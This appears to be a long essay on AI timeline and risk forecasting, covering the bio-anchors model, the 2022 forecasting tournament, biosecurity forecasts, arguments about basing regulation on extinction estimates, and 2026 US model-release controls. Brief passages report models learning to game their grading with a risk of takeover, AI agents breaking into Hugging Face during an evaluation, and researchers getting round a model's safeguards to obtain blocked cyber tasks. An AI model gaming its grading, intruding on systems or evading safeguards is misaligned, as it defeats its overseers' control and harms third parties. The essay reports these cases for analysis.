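The model underestimated one input, the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update, expected effective computation, which counts both the raw operations and how efficiently algorithms use them, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year in a later comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithmic efficiency was improving by 200% a year, and Cotra had assumed about 30%. She had relied mainly on a single study of image-recognition programs, and had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

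Covering twelve factors of ten takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which moves a forecast from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. At the higher rates some analysts have estimated, nearly sevenfold a year for computation and sixfold for algorithms, it takes less than eight years. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gives 2030.

Yudkowsky had attacked the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue with imaginary opponents. He didn't trust the biological guesses, and he expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten article, develops the first complaint. Multiplying five rough guesses, each within a factor of about two, typically gives an answer within a factor of five, because the errors partly cancel. But a guess unrelated to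 the quantity being estimated ruins the answer, and averaging it with others doesn't fix it. More than 90% of the evolutionary total was computation by nematode worms, which seems to have little to do with how people became intelligent.

The article defends the model by arguing that its highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so that keeping only the human-brain guess gives nearly the same dates. The reply is that a process that generates absurd extremes gives us little reason to trust its middle guesses. The two also disagree about Yudkowsky's second complaint. In 2024, letting models work longer on each answer changed how capability scales with computation. The reply counts this as the sort of new method he had in mind, while the article treats the change as too small to qualify.

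Both sides are partly judging Cotra's forecast against other forecasts, because the arrival date of transformative AI is still unknown. The year 2030 looks right mostly because many people now expect a similar date. Six years of data also make it easier to know which input needs correcting. The firmest result is that effective computation grew three times as fast each year as Cotra had assumed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside critic, had spotted this weakness two years after her forecast. He expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model overconfident because it treated its main inputs as single values. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

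### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, with records of accurate prediction over periods of up to about two years, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate and existential risk. They answered 172 questions in four stages, exchanging written arguments within teams. Because some questions could not be scored until 2100, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say.

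In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

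Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument.

The samples weren't neutral. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, but only a fifth of the superforecasters did. The answer format may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave estimates six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought this had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but didn't say by how much.

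The superforecasters seem to have given the trend in AI little weight. When asked what the most expensive training run would cost by the end of 2024, many applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and the group's median forecast was $35 million. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI's estimates had passed this figure by 2023. Cotra had forecast a billion dollars for 2025, which was more than ten times Epoch's 2023 estimate. Putting the superforecasters' numbers into her model moves the median date for transformative AI to about 2090.

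The forecasters wouldn't have accepted the model anyway. With their own inputs, it implied a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they gave 3.75% when asked directly. For that question, the organisers defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The same group gave only a 3% chance of such a year by 2100, even though it can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070. The median forecasts for rare events evidently didn't come from any consistent calculation.

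Low expectations about AI's abilities explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. When asked to assume that very powerful AI would arrive by then, they more than quadrupled their extinction estimate, to above 1.5%. The AI experts gave 3% without that assumption. So even if the superforecasters had been badly wrong about capabilities, much of their disagreement with the experts about harm would have remained.

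This kind of forecast depends most on the assumption that some group of past events is similar enough to supply a base rate. AI as Normal Technology argues that no such group exists for human extinction by AI. It says we can learn nothing from the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution or industrial accidents about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one. The essay also rejects such probabilities as a basis for policy.

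### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers, including four about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
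|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated the progress, superforecasters by more. If the results on the four questions were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' picture of AI would be about 65. But the same wave of better models produced all four results, so a fair figure is closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between two and four.

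The experts' advantage disappeared once the other subjects were included. Both groups expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress in their own field than outsiders did. That expectation was correct only in AI, so the AI experts' better record may owe less to insight into AI than to a habit of expecting progress.

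Over two or three years, a simple rule that extended the current trend did at least as well as the individual participants and as the median of all 169. One reason is that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a mechanical rule does well on such questions.

Forecasters had made the same mistake before. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first professional forecasts for MATH and MMLU were so low that the true scores fell in the far upper tail of the predicted distributions. So people who discounted the trend in 2021 and 2022 underestimated what models would be able to do.

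Forecasters then seem to have learned from their earlier errors. In a survey about 2025, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some of them had expected companies to train models specifically for this benchmark. They were too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing a high score for fear of scrutiny.

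Forecasters' larger errors that year were underestimating the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two and overestimating how much the public would care about AI. Cotra's forecasts were similarly off, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, as she records in Planned Obsolescence. Progress in 2026 then exceeded forecasts again, including her own January prediction and AISI's expectations for its Zero Energy range.

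### Biology, where forecasts missed in both directions

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute then asked the same question assuming that models had reached various levels of skill. If a model could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the expert median rose to 1.5%.

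Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. AI models had probably also passed another of the study's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats. Specialists who were thinking hard about this danger were therefore off by at least five years on a skill that existed within months of their answers.

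If the risk is 0.3% overall and 1.5% when the threshold has been met, the forecasters' estimates imply at most a one-in-five chance of meeting it in time. This limit is rough, because the figures are medians from a group rather than one person's views. By the forecasters' own numbers, news of o3's result should have multiplied the median expert's estimate by five.

A later group of forecasters didn't behave that way. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of whether models help novices with real laboratory work, and asked forecasters to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial and the forecasts. The forecasters' median probability of an epidemic in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. They were different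 people from the earlier group, and some may not have known about o3. But it is also possible that people thought less of the test once a model had passed it. Benson-Tilsen complained that people forget to make the same update about conversation.

The trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks. Half the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Both groups had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, with all the materials but very little instruction.

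| Share of novices who finished all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the groups were the same size, about five people finished in one and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit from the models. But it is strong evidence against the median forecast, which implied that about 20 of the people with models would finish. The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

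Forecasters predicted gains in written knowledge years too late and gains in practical help too early, for much the same models. An overall trend can't correct both errors, because correcting one makes the other worse. The trial used models from summer 2025, and nobody has published a repeat with current ones. The forecasters expected the success rate of novices using models to rise only slowly, from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030. Those figures may also be underestimates.

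### Whether accuracy about capabilities helps with forecasts of harm

The tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who predict the near future well also agree about the distant future. So far, they do not. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

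Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who predicted the laboratory trial best saw slightly less risk of a large outbreak in 2028, with a median of 0.18% against 0.3% for everyone. After learning the result, the whole group lowered its estimate only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it, which is odd because most of them should have found the result reassuring. When asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised novices' success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%, only about twice the original figure, because in their view an attacker would still need motive, materials and some luck.

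We also can't expect to learn soon from experience which forecasters of harm are good. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is slightly more probable on the first estimate, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. It would take around 250 years without an epidemic for the ratio to reach 20.

If a forecaster underestimated AI's scores in 2022, that is a good reason to distrust their dates for new capabilities. It is a much weaker reason to replace a 0.38% estimate of extinction risk with one of 3%, since most of the difference between those estimates seems to come from beliefs about what people and machines will do with the capabilities.

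### Positions in late 2026

Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon have become common among people who build or test AI. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg. Earlier in the year Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder was mid-2028. Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research entirely during 2026, meaning that firing every human researcher would slow progress by only a quarter. With less than a month of 2026 left, companies report that people still supply most of the main ideas.

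Paul Christiano went further, saying at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. He based this partly on how models are trained. He thinks training rewards them for getting high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Capability trends can't establish this, because it is a claim about how models tend to behave. "High" isn't a number, so it will be hard to say how wrong he was if no takeover happens by the end of 2029.

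Other early dates have met scepticism from people who also worry about AI. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance, though it gave the company some credit for committing to a date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes both the year's jumps in revenue and mathematics and AI's continuing trouble running a business, and offers four reasons why long timelines are still possible. Benson-Tilsen's figure in 2025 was about 1% by 2030.

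In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they don't assume that automating AI research ends in superintelligence. Someone could accept Legg's forecast for 2028 and still agree with them about most of what happens afterwards.

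In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. The question resolves with the tournament's next batch in 2030, two years after the dates Legg and Kokotajlo have given for AGI.

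## The argument that weak evidence should not drive central planning

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the risk of extinction from AI, and AI experts gave 3%. Someone choosing a career can act on either estimate and bear the consequences, but a government that restricts AI development decides for everybody, including people who think both estimates are guesses. Some critics of restrictions therefore accept forecasts from scaling gains as a basis for private decisions but not for decisions that bind a whole country.

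Central planning here means one decision that directs or binds a whole field, industry or country, as against many separate decisions. The argument against resting it on weak evidence goes like this:

- (a) The scaling record is weak or disputed evidence of danger.
- (b) A central plan makes everyone's errors the same error, lacks knowledge that only people on the spot have, and is hard to undo.
- (c) Coercion needs reasons that the people it binds can accept.
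- (d) So private actors may bet on weak evidence, but planners may not.

The parts of this argument come from different people. Witkin's dismissal of METR's benchmark is a strong version of (a). The economist Friedrich Hayek is the main source for (b), though he was writing about national economies in the 1940s. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, state (c) and the distinction in (d) in a 2024 essay on extinction forecasts. That essay doesn't mention Hayek, so none of them makes the whole argument.

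### Whether anyone can justify a probability of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can put a probability on a unique event. They object to governments acting on that probability, because a government has to explain its restrictions to the people they affect, and so needs a forecaster who can justify the number to a sceptic.

One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events. Car insurers do this, and although choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%, the estimate is still good enough for their business. If Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to base rates is correct, a probability of extinction by AI can't be justified this way.

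Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Researchers can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin farming. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasts based on the brain's computation, like Cotra's, rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

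Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with neither kind of support cannot rely on a good record instead, because a record shows almost nothing about skill at forecasting rare events. They compare an exact forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with a cautious one, who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The cautious forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster had the better score.

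That figure assumes the two people forecast different events. If both forecast the same events, the figure falls to roughly 100,000, because their scores then differ only on the rare ones. The 2022 tournament had only 172 questions, so the conclusion still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may add to the bias. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so someone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to report the higher figure. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. That choice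 reflects a view about who should bear the burden of proof, and it gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asked by how much. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers, which makes it hard to see where two people disagree.

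In her example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

These numbers contain a mistake that supports her point. A 1% chance of later raising the estimate to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the sceptic's present estimate. By conservation of expected evidence, the sceptic's figure of one in a million is therefore at least ten times too low. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

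Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 the combined forecast on Metaculus gave a 34% chance of an invasion. It rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, some newspapers and magazines were predicting no invasion. This is good evidence that a crowd can forecast an event with few close precedents. It is weaker support for extinction forecasts, because wars are common enough to provide some base rate and this question was settled within weeks.

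The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Hickman thinks much of the value for policymakers lies in identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, not in its exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also approve of forecasting milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, provided that they are carefully defined, because forecasters can build a track record on them. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little because the question defined parity by graduate exams.

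So even by their standard, a government could use a forecast that models will soon break into most company networks. Premise (a) is much stronger against a probability of extinction than against a forecast of hacking skill, which evaluators have measured directly for several years.

The critics' recent position relies even less on doubts about capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that progress will be fast and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a broad set of defences, centred on society's ability to absorb harm, rather than limits on who can have a model. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics both assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle in society, which makes slowing AI look like the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues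 concede that slowing down can buy valuable time. They also want early warnings, and plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers.

### One plan, one error

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. The knowledge is scattered, as when a shipper knows that a certain vessel is about to sail half empty, and it goes out of date before a planner can collect it. Prices convey some of this knowledge. If a source of tin is lost, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users cut back without needing to know why.

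With AI, too, a hospital's technicians know whether they can repair their systems this month, and a security company knows whether a new model is helping it find flaws. An official who sets one release date for everybody doesn't have this information.

This objection has two limits. Prices reflect the costs that buyers and sellers bear, but not the harm a sale does to others, so developers can't learn from prices that a model could help someone start an epidemic. Knowledge about what the newest models can do is also not very scattered, since a handful of companies and evaluators such as AISI have most of it. Hayek's point is therefore stronger against a plan for how people should use AI than against a pre-release test of what a model can do. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted bans on poisonous substances and mainly asked that governments set general rules and announce them in advance.

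Central planning can lead every group to make the same error. Suppose ten groups each choose a strategy, and each choice has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the choices are independent, three groups will be wrong on average, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 170,000. If one planner with the same 30% chance of error chooses for all ten, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten are wrong is 30%. When one success is enough, as in a search for a vaccine, this is a strong reason to leave the choices separate.

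Separate decisions protect us when the outcome depends on the best choice anyone makes, but for some dangers it depends on the worst choice, and a single decision-maker can be safer. Suppose ten companies independently decide whether their new models are safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a disastrous one. The chance that at least one company does so is 65%. If a single authority no wiser than the companies made one decision instead, the chance would be 10%. This example ignores the cost of wrongly blocking a safe model, and real companies' errors are correlated, which would lower the 65%.

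Some plans are much harder to undo than others. A law that sets up an agency may last for decades, while an emergency order can expire in a month. Some private decisions are harder to undo than either. If a company publishes a model's weights, people will download them and the company can't get them back.

### Reasons that the people bound can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think this matters most when a policy's burdens are large and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on publishing model weights would require people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a danger that may never arise.

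Taken literally, the principle would rule out much of what governments ordinarily do. Central banks set interest rates using forecasts that many economists reject, and cities build barriers against floods that may not come. The principle is more plausible as a demand for a public explanation that people who disagree can at least examine and challenge.

People who live with a risk haven't agreed to it either. One reader of the 2024 essay accepted that extinction forecasts are unreliable, but replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or that they would make things worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked that the policies also help if the risk is high, which seems fair.

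The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology with ordinary problems such as inequality. That is a good reason to consider the harm a mistaken restriction could do. But a policy designed for an ordinary technology could also make matters much worse if AI turns out not to be one, so the argument doesn't establish that wrongly leaving AI alone would do less harm than wrongly restricting it.

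### Private bets with other people's losses

Narayanan and Kapoor say extinction forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers, and question only their use in public policy. If someone invests in chips because they believe scaling will continue, and it doesn't, they lose their own money.

A company that trains a powerful model can also impose losses on people who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the platform and its users had no say in the evaluation that led to the break-in. Some people inside the companies share this concern. Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. It also quotes Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that every leading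 AI company works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing.

So the line in premise (d) is in the wrong place. It should depend on whether the person making the bet bears the loss, so a developer of dangerous models has as much to justify as a regulator. The regulator wouldn't necessarily decide better, because officials also make decisions whose losses fall on others, and they have less technical knowledge than the companies.

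### The probability at which a measure pays

Anyone who has to choose, public or private, can compare the cost of a measure with the loss it would prevent. If a measure costs c and removes a fraction r of the risk of a loss L, it is worth taking when the probability p of that loss satisfies

p > c / (r × L)

The decision threshold is the probability of a loss above which a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a measure costs 1 and halves the risk of a loss of 200. If the loss has probability p, the measure saves 100 × p on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 1%. Most people know this reasoning from fire insurance, which they buy every year although a fire in any given year is very unlikely.

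A low probability can therefore justify action if the stakes are high enough. Evidence changes the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold, which is 1% here. A likelihood ratio of 1.2, the invented figure for one on-trend model release, raises a probability of 0.9% to about 1.08%, so the measure becomes worth taking. The same ratio raises 0.3% to 0.36% and 10% to 11.8%, and neither change crosses the threshold. A ratio of 1.2 changes the choice only for someone who starts between about 0.83% and 1%. Even then the change matters little, because at 1.08% the measure is worth only 0.08 more than it costs.

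The ratio of 1.2 applies to the hypothesis that dangerous capabilities will come, not directly to the loss. Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 20%, and the loss has a 5% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and none otherwise. The probability of the loss is then 1%. An on-trend release raises the probability of the hypothesis to 23% and that of the loss to 1.15%. A better estimate of the 5% could matter much more. If it were 1%, the probability of the loss would be 0.2%, and no plausible run of on-trend releases would make the measure worthwhile.

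The risk threshold for taking a measure falls as its cost falls. A measure that also halves the risk but costs 0.05 is worth taking if the risk is above 0.05%. The table gives the net value of three measures at each of the two median risk estimates from the tournament.

| Cost of a measure that halves the risk | Threshold | Net value if the probability is 0.38% | Net value if it is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
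| 0.05 | 0.05% | +0.33 | +2.95 |
| 1 | 1% | −0.62 | +2.00 |
| 5 | 5% | −4.62 | −2.00 |

These two people's probability estimates differ by a factor of eight, but they agree about the cheapest and the most expensive measures. They need to settle who is right only to decide on the measure in between. Both can support the cheapest measure for their own reasons, which is one way to meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for reasons that people can accept. However, cheap measures usually remove less of the risk. If the measure costing 0.05 removed only 5% of the risk, the probability needed to justify it would rise to 0.5%, and the person whose estimate is 0.38% would no longer support it.

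Thresholds also help show what a probability estimate commits someone to. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. At that probability, a measure that halves the risk of a loss of 200 would be worth up to 15, fifteen times the cost in the main example. Narayanan and Kapoor thought her figure was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic.

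They are right that the method breaks down when the loss has no limit. If extinction counts as the loss of every life that might ever exist, L is so large that almost any probability is above the threshold. They compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is supposed to be reason enough to believe in God. With an L this large, evidence cannot change the decision, because no realistic finding would bring the probability below the threshold. The same reasoning could justify opposite policies, since a ban on AI development could also have a tiny chance of causing extinction, for example by leaving people without a cure for some future plague. A planner can avoid this problem by limiting L to losses people can weigh against other public goods. A loss of billions of lives would still justify a great deal at a probability of 1%.

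Another reader raised the problem that r is hard to estimate, because knowing the probability of doom is not enough to work out how much a given policy would reduce it. For asteroids, we can estimate the risk if nobody did anything, then estimate how much deflecting one would reduce it. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make models more controllable as part of making them useful, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work. An error in r moves the threshold as much as an equal error in the loss.

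### Waiting for better evidence

Planners can usually act later instead of now, and economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value. Suppose the loss of 200 has a probability of 2%, so a measure that costs 1 and halves the risk is worth 1 on average after its cost. If a test in a year's time will show for certain whether the danger is real, a planner who waits will pay for the measure only in the 2% of cases where it is needed, and the average value rises to 1.98.

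Waiting is also risky, because a real danger might strike before the test is finished, and the loss would be irreversible. In this example, waiting is better unless a real danger would have at least about a 50% chance of striking during the year. If the probability of the loss is 10% instead of 2%, acting now is better if a real danger would have at least about a 9% chance of striking during the year.

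If the measure is temporary, costing 0.1 a year for ten years, and the planner can cancel it after the test, acting now is worth about 1.88. It then beats waiting if a real danger has more than about a 5% chance of striking in the first year. Temporary measures are the best answer to the worry that plans are hard to undo, and a planner with weak evidence has much more reason to adopt a rule that expires than one that doesn't.

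All this assumes that the test will produce an answer. The planner would learn very little from another year of rising benchmark scores, so waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to run tests that could come out differently. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, which is what waiting requires. Toby Ord, however, thinks the uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is unlikely to go away until it is upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He compares officials who choose whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

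### The control of model releases in the United States

In 2026 the US government began to control the release of leading AI models, which offers a practical test of the argument. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly gives no authority to create a mandatory licence. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, and some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

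Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 after nineteen days, having agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

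The government relied on a report about Fable 5's safeguards, not on the scaling trend. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the safeguards and got the model to do cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things and that defenders did them routinely, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. If they were right, the dispute was mostly about r, the share of the risk that the shutdown removed. Suppose a shutdown does 1 unit of harm and is meant to prevent a loss of 200 units. If Fable 5 were unique and the shutdown halved the risk, it would be justified when the probability of the loss exceeded 1%. If attackers could switch to other models and the shutdown removed only 5% of the risk, that threshold would be 10%. The public can't tell which case it was, because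 the government did not disclose a specific threat.

Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials cleared it for general release about two weeks later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, drew the same conclusion. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the June order may have been legitimate, but he objects to a president holding this power alone and in secret. For example, an administration could secretly name its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave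 out the other party's.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies under it could share models with foreign governments.

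The four-part argument applies unevenly here. Premise (a) hardly applies to a framework that tests hacking skill directly, since it measures the skill instead of inferring it from a trend. Premise (b) applies to the June shutdown, because one decision took two models away from all their users at once, including defenders. The government reversed it within weeks, but the habit of asking permission has outlasted the order. Premise (c) is the most damaging, because people can't accept or reject reasons they aren't allowed to see. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) makes the related complaint that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but that doesn't require hiding the criteria.

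A commentary in Just Security objects from the other direction. It says the order's main flaw is that the review isn't mandatory, because a voluntary system can't bind an unwilling developer. Careful companies can't solve this problem of the worst decision among ten by volunteering. Kristian Stout, quoted in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, approves of treating AI as a security issue without requiring a permit for every model, but worries that the review could favour established companies and slow innovation.

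The Atlantic Council article proposes rules that would answer much of this. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice companies get and how they can appeal. Before an emergency shutdown, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The expiry date makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence, for the same reason the temporary measure did better in the example above. But requiring "ongoing harm" would prevent the government from acting on a test such as Zero Energy before anybody had used the model to attack a real network. A finding of likely serious harm, with the same expiry date, would cover that case.

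The most recent step relies on companies checking themselves. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed an accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of 2026, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Auditors might provide some of the missing explanation, but the companies will choose and pay them.

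### Where a research field puts its effort

People in a field can all make the same mistake without a central planner. Benson-Tilsen, who argued in the 2025 debate on induction that people lack grounds for expecting AGI soon, thinks this has happened in work on reducing extinction risk. He considers making people more intelligent an important, though slower, strategy. He has asked more than five funders about it, and each told him it didn't matter because AGI would come too soon. He believes nearly all the money and effort follows a consensus that most of the people who share it never checked for themselves.

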